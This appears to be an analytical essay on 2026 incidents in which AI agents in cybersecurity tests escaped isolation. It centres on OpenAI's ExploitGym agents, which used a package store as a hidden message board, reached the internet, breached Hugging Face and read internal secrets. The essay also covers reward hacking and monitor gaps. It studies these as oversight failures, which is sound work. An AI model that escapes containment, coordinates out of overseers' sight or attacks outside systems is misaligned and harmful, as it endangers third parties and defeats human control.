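Cloud companies publish which security tasks are theirs and which are the customer's. Under Amazon's "shared responsibility model", Amazon secures the buildings, the hardware and the software that runs the service, while the customer secures what it puts there and many of the network settings. For banks and other financial firms, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, also requires contracts with technology suppliers to set out each side's rights and obligations in writing. A bank remains responsible for complying with the law even when a supplier does the work.

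In August OpenAI said that it would review how it agrees on scope, isolation, monitoring, stop conditions and incident notification with outside testers. Those headings could form the basis of a written split. A minimal one for an offline cybersecurity test might look like this:

| Task | Who does it | Who checks it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the test may use the internet | Developer | Supplier | Signed setting for this test |
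| Block outside connections | Supplier | Developer | Failed attempt to connect from the test machine |
| Compare fictional names with real domains | Supplier | Developer | Dated search results |
| Watch traffic during the run | Supplier | Developer | Alerts that reach both companies |
| Stop the run | Either company | The other company | Names of the people on duty |

The first row might well have exposed a misunderstanding, because one company would have had to write "on" or "off" and the other would have had to read it. Anthropic had written down its assumption for every test, but in a prompt to the model. Writing down who is responsible for what protects much less against misconfiguration, since both companies could have signed a form marked "off" while the machine stayed online. Capital One, an American bank, lost data on about 100 million people from Amazon's cloud in 2019 because of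 a badly configured firewall, although the bank was clearly responsible for managing it.

Proof of isolation, the second row, deals with both causes. The payment card industry's security standard requires companies that isolate their card data from the rest of their network to test that isolation at least once a year and after any change to it. AI test environments change more often, so a developer would need the proof before each run, from the machine the model will use and with the same settings. The run would start only after an attempt to connect had failed. This check would have caught the faults behind the Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google incidents, provided the connections were open from the start. Anthropic's incident runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, so repeating the check during a run would make sense.

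The check would not reveal an unknown flaw, like the one OpenAI's models used on their way to Hugging Face. It also would not help when testers want models to have internet access. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately allowed access in a July test, and models from OpenAI and another developer took 19 actions that the institute considered out of bounds. But the institute knew the connection was open, so it had a reason to watch it. Its security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour of detection.

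The right to inspect a supplier would have helped least on its own. The EU act gives this right to banks whose suppliers support critical functions. If a developer had inspected Irregular once a year, and the fault lasted about six months, the visit would have had roughly an even chance of happening during the fault. Even then, the inspector would have had to test the connection, since reading Irregular's isolation policy would not have revealed the fault. Inspection is more useful for checking that the supplier carries out the proof before each run.

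Testing firms have a reasonable objection to being inspected. Their results are more credible if the developer cannot pressure the firms, and a developer that sees the exercises in advance could train its model to pass. But a contract can limit an inspection to the network settings, which an inspector can examine without seeing the exercises.

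## Warning signs that were seen and not acted on

Nobody noticed the open connections in Irregular's tests for months, but OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble three times in the weeks before its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The first two times, work continued. The third time, it stopped but restarted within two days. Most of the record comes from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

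The models were taking a test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off. The models worked as agents, taking many steps on their own, on machines that OpenAI intended to keep off the internet. But they could fetch software from Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own network. Agents used the store to post messages to one another, and eventually to get out of the test environment.

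### Fifty-five days

The problems began during training, well before the July test. On 12 May an agent that was missing a file left a note in Artifactory asking whether another agent had it, and other agents soon added notes. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet. Around that date a team at OpenAI saw an agent using this message board and found internet access that the rules did not allow. OpenAI has not identified the team or said what the team did next. Whoever was running the training could presumably have paused it, but OpenAI does not report a pause or any other decision.

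A security gap left open during training can become more dangerous over time, because the model learns from whatever earns rewards. The model that later led the attack, an internal research prototype, trained during the weeks when agents had the message board and internet access. In some training tasks, agents earned rewards for probing parts of the system they should have left alone, and such probing became more common. OpenAI thinks that rewarding improvised communication probably made a message board a more obvious option for the model in July.

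On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. OpenAI does not give the staff's reasons, or say who received the advice and made the final decision. The responders apparently did not discover that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory the day before.

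The run might have gone on longer if the agents' traffic had not crashed Artifactory late on 4 July. Responders looked again on 5 July and this time found the administrator-level compromise. They took the store offline, rebuilt it and withdrew the agents' credentials, and on 6 July OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw. The leaders responsible for incident detection and response could presumably have kept the tests suspended for longer, but they did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and OpenAI has not named the person who approved the restart.

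Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were on the internet again. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, ran their own code on 41 of its live servers and downloaded four private code repositories, without anyone at OpenAI knowing. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, which draws on Reuters, dates the first contact to about 20 July, perhaps because the earlier exchange was not about the cause of the attack.

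At 12:03 on 19 July the monitoring tool raised another alert. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime agents had read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its breach. OpenAI had connected its agents to that breach about 55 days after the first sighting and a week after the attack ended.

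### The weaknesses that OpenAI names

Many research workloads shared one Artifactory credential by design. The agents could all read and write in the same place, so they didn't need a software flaw to start the first message board. When workloads share a credential, investigators can't easily tell from the logs which workload did what, and revoking the credential cuts off everyone who uses it. OpenAI removed this credential from new workloads only after the discovery of 5 July.

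OpenAI had monitoring systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It used these systems, its most promising monitoring, on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that accompanied the technical report, OpenAI claims that the current version of these systems would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour.

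The gap between what responders found and what leaders knew is harder to excuse. By 27 June responders had established that agents were using a message board, but eight days later the leaders handling the next incident did not know it existed. OpenAI's explanation, which is plausible, is that misbehaviour by agents does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A security responder might regard hacking as normal during a hacking test, while an alignment researcher, who would have found the agents' conversations alarming, might never hear about them.

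OpenAI concedes in the post that weak escalation contributed to the incident. In the technical report, it wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. It was slightly franker in the post, where it wrote that they "should have" and so admitted that staff had seen enough to act on.

### Normalisation of deviance

Normalisation of deviance is the process by which a group comes to accept departures from its own standard because earlier departures did no harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term to explain why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, after years of evidence that hot gas was damaging the seals in its booster rockets. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds into the flight, killing its crew of seven.

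In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan describes how NASA came to accept increasing damage to the space shuttle's seals. The engineers' design assumed that hot gas would never damage the seals, but it did on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The engineers investigated and concluded that the damage was within a safety margin, and NASA flew again. When they found worse damage on later flights, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted rather than with the original design. Each acceptance went through the official reviews, so nobody had to break a rule.

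The concept applies only when a group sees repeated departures from its standard and shifts the standard to accommodate them. OpenAI's record shows repeated departures, but so far no single group that knew about all of them. Nothing published suggests that the on-call staff on 27 June had heard about the May sighting. The response on 5 July also counts against applying the concept here, because people who had come to see such a compromise as normal would be unlikely to have opened a security incident and taken the store offline.

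OpenAI's on-call staff may not have acted on the warning because they were used to seeing models cheat. Models often earn rewards in ways their designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI says this is a long-standing problem that affects all current leading models, and that it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has observed. To staff who see cheating every day, an agent's search for a way around the test could easily look like more of the same. This is conjecture unless OpenAI publishes the staff's reasoning.

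Vaughan's idea of "structural secrecy" matches the record more closely. She used the term for the way that dividing an organisation into units keeps people from seeing what others know, even when nobody is hiding anything. In May one team had seen forbidden internet access. In June the on-call staff had seen agents passing messages and moving through the network, and in July the leaders knew of a compromised package store. Each group could treat what it saw as a limited problem. A company with structural secrecy needs somebody to gather what each group knows, rather than to compare current practice with the original standard, as it would if it had normalised a risk.

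*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times article of 29 September, which describes messages the newspaper had seen. According to the article, two employees told top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees spoke anonymously, and their emails may seem more prescient in hindsight than they did at the time. Still, the gap they described resembles the one that OpenAI later admitted. Vaughan rejected the popular theory that NASA's managers had knowingly gambled to keep to a schedule. If the newspaper's account is right, OpenAI's executives came closer to knowingly trading safety for speed than she thought NASA's managers had, although accepting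 limited monitoring does not mean that they expected a break-in.

### Who could have stopped the test

Stop authority is a named person's recognised power to halt a test, training run or release. Manufacturers have long given ordinary workers a version of it. On Toyota's assembly lines, anyone can pull a cord to call for help, and the line stops if nobody solves the problem in time. This depends on workers knowing they may pull the cord and on managers not punishing them when the problem turns out to be trivial.

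OpenAI's staff had some power to interrupt work, since they took Artifactory offline on 5 July and began shutting down ExploitGym on 19 July. But the record suggests that nobody in particular was responsible for using that power. On 27 June the on-call staff "advised", which usually means that someone else makes the decision, but OpenAI's account mentions no one else. That may only be loose wording. But OpenAI's promise of clearer rules on who can stop or restart a run implies that the old rules were unclear.

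After OpenAI decided to stop, staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work with the prototype's family of models. On 29 July they shut down another version that they had missed. A person with the authority to stop such work also needs a reliable list of everything that is running.

The decision to restart on 7 July probably mattered more than any decision to stop. Responders had asked what was wrong with Artifactory and had repaired it. If a named person had been required to explain, before the restart, what the agents had been doing there, that person would have had to look for the agents' messages, which were probably in the storage that responders had preserved, or ask the staff who had handled the 27 June alert. Rebuilding Artifactory wiped the agents' message board, but agents had a new one by 8 July.

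### Unknown flaws or ordinary lapses

OpenAI wrote in its post that the incident should never have happened, but its account emphasizes previously unknown software flaws and a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", both of which were hard to foresee. Critics reply that ordinary isolation and escalation would have been enough.

OpenAI's claim that the flaws were unknown is well supported for those that opened the way to Hugging Face. But the first message board required no flaw, and some of the damage to OpenAI's own network on 19 July, which was not part of the attack on Hugging Face, involved a publicly known flaw in an operating system. The claim also carries less weight after 5 July, because staff knew by then that agents had found one new flaw in Artifactory. Anyone planning the restart had good reason to suppose that the same agents, working on the same program, might find another.

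The kind of connection test that would have caught the fault in Irregular's environments would probably have passed here if run before the restart, because three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed on 6 July. Ordinary discipline would therefore have had to include more than checking that outside access was blocked, such as keeping these models away from that store or closely watching how they used it.

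OpenAI's "confluence" explanation is less convincing. OpenAI uses the word about the models' behaviour, not its own security, and lists three factors: impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages from other agents. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and ExploitGym's developers had said that some might be impossible. OpenAI had deliberately trained the prototype to be persistent. Staff had seen the messages in May and again in June. By 7 July, then, each factor was either a known feature of the test or something someone at the company had observed.

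The ingredients were also not independent, so their combination was less rare than it looks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents that looked for a way to cheat were usually those with an impossible task, and that looking led them to notice one another. OpenAI's own figures are consistent with this, since 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the 198 that no model had solved.

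The critics first argue that the test environment did not need a live connection to Artifactory. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that people or other agents could have fetched the packages and put them somewhere read-only. He added that high-security tests often run behind a device that lets data through in only one direction. Working this way would be slow for general research, which needs many different packages. But ExploitGym has a fixed list of tasks, so OpenAI could perhaps have prepared most of what the agents needed in advance. OpenAI removed Artifactory from that research environment after the incident, which suggests that it could manage without it.

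Before OpenAI published its report, Keirstead also thought that nobody had been monitoring the environment. The alert of 27 June shows he was wrong, but this hardly helps OpenAI, because it means a tool worked and people decided not to act on its alert.

Their second premise is that OpenAI knew enough. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), the security specialist Jake Williams argues that the security team clearly knew agents were exploiting Artifactory but did not add enough monitoring to detect the next attempt. He calls this "nothing short of negligence". The evidence supports his factual claims well for the period after 5 July, but the charge of negligence is less fair to the responders' effort. Within two days they had blocked the known routes, restricted what agents could request from Artifactory and notified its maker.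 They treated the problem as a software fault, but what the agents were trying to do was also part of it.

Engineers at OpenAI understood the general danger. The Stack reported that on 1 July, four days after the on-call staff gave their advice, Abhishek Bhardwaj of OpenAI told a conference that models might attack the systems around them in an "overzealous" attempt to help. Unnamed people told the Financial Times that someone had warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident", according to an extract in OODA Loop's *OpenAI hacking incident exposes mounting risks in AI arms race*. Newport, in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue*, concludes from that reporting that the companies already knew the risk. California's attorney general went further when he sued OpenAI in November, calling the attack the "predictable result" of its culture, according to Khaleej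 Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). This general awareness shows that somebody could have imagined the accident, but it is weaker evidence that the person on call on 27 June should have recognised it.

The critics must also show that acting would have worked, and the evidence for that is mixed. Responders interrupted the tests on 5 July, but agents were back on the internet about a day after the restart. A short stop on 27 June, followed by the same kind of repair, might have ended the same way. Stopping the tests until someone had read the agents' messages would very probably have prevented this breach, because the messages would have shown agents sharing ways to get around their limits. The critics are therefore right about escalation, but their case on isolation is a little weaker because it depends on how much research OpenAI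 should have been willing to slow down.

### Allowing for hindsight

People who know how an event turned out tend to think they would have predicted it. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, and told some of them how it had ended. Those people rated that ending as more likely than people who had not been told, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Readers of OpenAI's timeline are in the same position. The timeline lists the few alerts that mattered, but OpenAI has not published how many others its staff investigated in May and June and rightly dismissed.

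The May sighting is the hardest to judge for this reason. It might have reached a team that was dealing with dozens of oddities from several training runs. Judging the 27 June alert depends less on hindsight. By the end of that investigation, the responders knew that agents in a hacking test were moving through a network outside their intended limits, which was a containment failure whether or not it harmed anyone outside the company.

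Stopping the run could be justified without predicting an attack on Hugging Face. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that only one such finding in 50 would lead to a breach of another company, and that a pause to investigate would always prevent it. Pausing is then worthwhile if a breach would do more than 50 times as much harm as the pause. Halting one evaluation for two days wastes some computing time and delays a result. After the breach, OpenAI paused training of its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold, and Hugging Face had losses of its own. The ratio was probably well above 50. If responders confirmed findings like this every week, the company would be pausing constantly and the calculation would change, but findings that frequent would indicate a much more serious problem.

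### Would discipline have been enough?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have a serious accident, however well people run it. The book grew out of his work on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Complexity means that small failures interact in ways operators do not expect and cannot see at the time, and tight coupling means that each step follows the last so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody can intervene. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add complexity of their own.

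OpenAI's research network was complex. Artifactory was partly a safety measure, meant to keep test machines from contacting public software sites directly, but the agents got out through it. The coupling tightened over time. Once the agents were running code on one of Hugging Face's machines, they gained high-level access across several groups of them in less than 13 hours, too fast for any committee to keep up. But the breach came about 46 days after the first sighting and 14 days after the on-call staff's advice. An evaluation can be postponed for a week, unlike an aircraft, which cannot stop in mid-air, or a nuclear reactor, which keeps producing heat after it is shut down. Perrow's theory therefore gives OpenAI a fair defence for the hours after 11 July, but very little for the weeks before.

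Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, were more hopeful than Perrow. In the 1980s they studied organisations that ran hazardous, complex systems with surprisingly few accidents, such as air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. On a carrier, even a junior sailor can halt flight operations. Karl Weick, who built on this work, tells of a seaman who reported losing a tool on the deck. Commanders diverted all airborne aircraft to bases on land until someone found it, and commended the seaman at a ceremony the next day. In Weick's account, high-reliability organisations treat a small anomaly as a possible symptom of a larger problem, and let the person who knows most about a problem decide what to do, regardless of rank.

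By that standard the decision of 27 June looks poor, because responders had found something more serious than a lost tool. But the Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, so it could not show that their habits produced those records. Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found more close calls than the official record had suggested, and his conclusions were closer to Perrow's. The comparison with aircraft carriers is also limited, because their crews practise the same operations for decades, while an AI developer tests a new model every few months.

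Some researchers told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, a position close to Perrow's. They may well be right, but halting a test to investigate an unexplained anomaly is a different kind of safeguard, and it becomes more valuable as confidence in containment declines.

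### What the outside reviewers examined

OpenAI invited two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them free use of its models, which they valued at about $400,000.

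The investigation was independent but narrow. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the reviewers read dated from 7 July or later. The investigation excluded the May training incidents, the later compromise of OpenAI's own network, the company's internal investigation and its planned repairs. The period did include the alert of 27 June and the restart of 7 July, but the reviewers asked what the agents did and why, not what the staff decided. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text. The reviewers stated that, except where noted, none of the removed information was important to their conclusions.

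They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was not part of their task. OpenAI did engage outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was also assisting the lawyers helping with OpenAI's response. Apart from what employees have told journalists, the public therefore has only OpenAI's own account of its decisions in late May, on 27 June and on 7 July. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had also left out the instructions it gave the agents. An outside investigator who wanted to know why the run continued would need to start with the on-call log for 27 June and whatever message approved the restart on 7 July.

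## How mature safety and security practice is at fast-growing developers

The on-call log for 27 June might explain why one of OpenAI's runs continued, but whether another team would decide better on another night depends on how mature the company's practice is. Practice is mature when staff do a task the same way each time, someone records how often it fails, and it still gets done when the engineer who knows most about it is away. An employee who checks every release from memory may prevent leaks for years, but this practice is immature because the protection ends when that employee leaves.

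The idea of rating maturity comes from software contracting. In the late 1980s the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed a five-level maturity scale to help the US Defense Department judge its suppliers. At the lowest level, projects succeeded mainly through individuals' efforts.

### Two ways of grading

Version 2.0 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's Cybersecurity Framework (NIST, 2024) describes four tiers of security management. In Tier 1, "Partial", a company deals with risks irregularly and case by case. In Tier 2, "Risk Informed", managers have approved certain practices, but these may not apply across the whole company, and staff share security information informally. In Tier 3, "Repeatable", the company has written policies that staff carry out as intended and review, and it routinely shares security information internally.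 In Tier 4, "Adaptive", the company also changes its practices in response to past events and near-real-time information about threats.

Some of the conduct in 2026 resembles Tier 2. On 5 July, OpenAI's leaders did not know what its on-call staff had found eight days earlier, which suggests that staff were sharing information informally. Tier 2 companies also know that suppliers bring risks but do not act on them "consistently or formally", which fairly describes how four developers came to rely on Irregular's network settings. But a tier is meant to describe ordinary practice, and these were unusual lapses. A company may also run its office network at Tier 3 and its evaluation environments at Tier 1.

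The tiers are of little use for comparing companies. According to NIST's guide to using them (2024), a company's leadership generally chooses the tier the company should meet and may rewrite the tier descriptions.

RAND, an American research organisation, grades security by the kind of attacker it should withstand. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. It lists 38 ways of stealing weights, estimates which attackers could use each one, and sets out the defences needed at five security levels. Each level includes the defences of the levels below it. The third column of the table gives only a few of these measures.

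| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Some of the practices it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Internal reviews; basic incident response |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Monitoring of system settings; reviews of suppliers' security; qualified responders always available |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and the company's own insiders | Security rules enforced by code; two independent layers of security |
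| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | A security team with the power to refuse compromises; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Security ahead of keeping services running; eight independent layers |

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible", and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep everybody out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation.

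These levels concern the theft of weights, so a developer could in principle reach SL3 and still test its models in a poorly isolated environment. But the lower levels consist largely of the routine work that failed in 2026. For example, SL3 includes enforcing rules through code, whereas the Claude Code release depended on an employee remembering a step. The layers are also relevant because Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) concedes that the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense" in the tests that reached the internet.

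### What outsiders have found

No developer publishes an independently verified security level. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights hosted by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said before giving an estimate that the developers' levels were not publicly stated anywhere.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay that predates the July incidents, puts frontier developers at roughly SL3. It gives no method for this estimate, although it notes that Anthropic had adopted a few measures closer to SL4, such as allowing only approved programs to run. It also describes Anthropic's recent lapses as evidence of "a low baseline security posture". The most serious was a reported breach in April 2026, in which unauthorised users reached the Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. A low baseline is hard to reconcile with the SL3 estimate because RAND's levels are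 cumulative. A company that neglects the SL2 work of monitoring settings and reviewing suppliers is not at SL3, even if it has added more advanced measures.

RAND's own researchers have been more cautious. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) draws on expert consultations and published literature to extend the scale to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. It says most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the lower-level measures. The experts also rated weaknesses in personnel and process as highly exploitable by every class of attacker, including amateurs. If they are right, spending on protection against foreign intelligence services will not make up for careless staff.

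The most systematic rating, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), covers safety more than security, which is not one of its six domains. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. Ten of the indicators concern information sharing, in which Anthropic earned its best grade, a B+. Sharing information is valuable, but it doesn't show that a company runs its operations well.

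The panel worked from public material and a voluntary company survey, and did not inspect any company's systems. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades do not reflect the break-in at Hugging Face or the faulty tests that came to light in July. The institute also campaigns for stricter control of AI, though the outside panel assigned the individual grades. Some of the institute's criticisms concern who has authority over safety decisions. It could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without the agreement of senior executives, and it urged OpenAI to stop letting its leaders override its internal safety advisers.

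Published safety frameworks, such as those that METR compared, add little here because they record undertakings, not practice.

A company's own disclosures can reveal more than any of these ratings. Anthropic disclosed in its risk report of 14 August that filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons had not been running on some conversations with contractors. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. An outsider checking Anthropic's published safeguards during those eleven months would have seen the filters listed and had no way to discover the gap. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing it, and a rating that punished such disclosures would discourage them. But because outsiders cannot detect such gaps themselves, nearly everything they know about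 practice inside these companies is either what the companies chose to disclose or what got out anyway.

Axios reported on 26 September 2026 that tens of thousands of episodes were under investigation, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number of occasions on which something could have gone wrong. For example, 30,000 episodes would be about 1 in 16,000 among 481 million transcripts, the number Anthropic searched after its own incidents, but 1 in 100 among three million.

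An episode under investigation may turn out to be harmless. Anthropic's own search flagged millions of transcripts but found no new serious incident. Some episodes may also share a cause, since one wrong setting can affect thousands of runs. A company that starts monitoring more of its work will find more to investigate, even if its practice is improving.

### Does fast growth cause the lapses?

A popular explanation for lapses at these companies is that they have grown too fast for their practices to keep up. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, wrote that it had grown from a little over 1,000 employees to more than 3,000 in the year he worked there. Even if nobody had left, about two-thirds of the staff would have been there for less than a year. He thought that growing that fast broke nearly everything, from internal communication to reporting lines.

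Anthropic says its annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $14 billion in February 2026. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) quotes the August risk report's statement that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code in Anthropic's products. Anthropic had put the share above 80% for May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

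Lapses that happen during rapid growth are weak evidence that growth caused them. Frontier developers have been growing fast for most of the time they have been important enough to study, so almost any lapse would coincide with growth. There is also no slow-growing frontier developer to compare them with.

Fast growth could lead to more errors in at least two ways. The simpler one is that a company that makes ten times as many changes to its systems will make ten times as many errors, even if its staff are as careful as before. Growth can also produce more work than reviewers can check, which is worse. As a hypothetical example, suppose reviewers can vet 200 new training tasks a month and 10% of new tasks are faulty. If the company doubles its output from 150 tasks a month to 300, the number of unvetted tasks rises from none to 100 a month, and about ten of those are faulty.

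Anthropic says that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments (the tasks and scoring rules a model learns from) faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to decide what to do about each problem the automatic checks flagged, and reviewers began to fall behind. The company also found that some training runs had accidentally used a model's written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because a model might learn to hide what it is thinking. It traced this to several misconfigurations, and other problems to untidy code that had built up over time. In April it froze changes to the training environments for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of those in use.

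Anthropic's security team had meanwhile concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. This account deserves some suspicion, because a company may prefer to blame its lapses on success. But Anthropic acted on it before the July incidents, at considerable cost, which makes it more believable.

Competition is the main alternative to growth as an explanation. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* that competitive pressures and inconsistent practice raised doubts about whether AI companies could regulate themselves. The two explanations overlap, because companies grow partly to keep up with one another, but they point to different remedies. A company whose reviewers cannot keep up can hire more reviewers or give them less to review. If a company won't slow down for fear that a rival will overtake it, a rule that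 binds both would help more. The New York Times account of OpenAI executives putting release dates first supports the competition explanation. The publicly accessible store of drafts at Anthropic does not, since leaving the setting unchanged gave the company no visible competitive advantage.

Another possibility is that developers are no more careless than before, but their models are more capable. A test machine with an unnoticed internet connection was much less dangerous when the model on it could not have broken into a company. This probably explains why an old kind of error had such serious results in 2026. It cannot explain the March leaks, which did not involve a model escaping. Anthropic expects the problem to get worse. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company predicts that capabilities will improve rapidly and commits to improving its preparedness "quickly and dramatically",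 listing security first.

Finally, AI developers may make errors at about the same rate as other software companies but attract more attention. This is hard to rule out, especially for the leaked source code, because nobody has published comparable error rates. If so, the claim that rapid growth causes the errors would be weaker, because many of those other companies are not growing as fast. It would still not be much of a defence, because an error rate that is tolerable in a photo-sharing service may be intolerable in a company that tests whether its models can break into other people's computers.

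Growth therefore seems to be a contributing cause, and the evidence is strongest where output outpaced review. Looking at a company that had decades to mature makes it easier to judge whether growth is a necessary cause.

### Microsoft in 2023

Microsoft was 48 years old and had more than 200,000 employees when hackers linked to China broke into its email service in the summer of 2023. They read the mail of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel with members from public agencies and private companies, concluded in April 2024 that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul.

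The hackers used a digital signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and should have retired. Employees used to replace such keys by hand, but the company stopped in 2021 after a replacement caused a major outage. It intended to automate the process but had not done so, and it had no alarm to warn the responsible teams that a key was too old. Safety had depended on a manual step, as it had with Claude Code, and Microsoft had dealt with the immediate disruption but left the underlying danger in place, as happened at OpenAI.

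Microsoft learned of the intrusion from the State Department, which had noticed unusual activity in its own logs. In September 2023 Microsoft published a probable explanation of how the hackers had obtained the key. It later realised that it had no evidence for part of this explanation, but corrected it only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

Microsoft's case is strong evidence that developers do not simply grow out of their lapses. The company had money, experience and one of the largest security staffs in the world. In 2002 Bill Gates told employees to choose security over new features whenever the two conflicted, but the Cyber Safety Review Board found that the company had since drifted away from that principle. Good security practice can apparently erode when managers stop insisting on it. RAND similarly observes that Microsoft, Google and American intelligence agencies,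 among others, invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches.

The comparison with Microsoft does not rule out growth as a cause of failures at younger companies. The same failure can have different causes, and Microsoft's cloud business had itself expanded enormously. Nor does one breach show that Microsoft was generally as immature as a start-up. The board found that other large cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked, so a big company could evidently do better. The difference seems to lie in what Microsoft's managers chose to maintain.

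### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

In August 2026, OpenAI presented a four-part repair plan after the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic described its changes in the post of 31 August. Completed changes deserve more weight than promises, although the evidence that they are complete comes mostly from the companies themselves.

| Company | Changes it says it has made | Unfinished or promised in August |
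|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Removed the package store from the research environment that its agents had escaped; stopped giving new workloads the shared credential | Clearer rules on who can stop or restart a run; a review of what it agrees with outside testers |
| Anthropic | Live monitoring that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person; stronger isolation for its high-risk internal cybersecurity tests | Fixing misconfigurations found in its own test environments; preventing employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards |

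OpenAI's completed changes are useful but closely tied to what went wrong in July, and removing a package store is a one-time fix. Clearer rules on stopping and restarting would do more for the company's maturity because they would also apply to incidents that do not involve a package store. Such rules are harder to confirm, however, because a company can issue one quickly but may not learn for months whether a tired employee feels able to use it.

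Anthropic's changes are broader and more specific. It now requires outside organisations that test its less restricted models to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and says it follows the same practices. Testers should also confirm that each task can be solved, a precaution as relevant to OpenAI's incident as to Anthropic's own. Anthropic has since added pre-release tests for the behaviour seen in its incidents, including a deliberately misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution, after conceding that its earlier checks had given no warning.

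The post also acknowledges that Anthropic's review of recent tests in its own environments found various misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise of outside systems. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about faulty training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Microsoft's exposed storage link also stayed up because a scanner's warning was dismissed as a false positive. More monitoring will not help much if the people who receive the warnings are overloaded or have learned to distrust them. The post does not give the number of alerts the new system produces or how long staff take to answer one.

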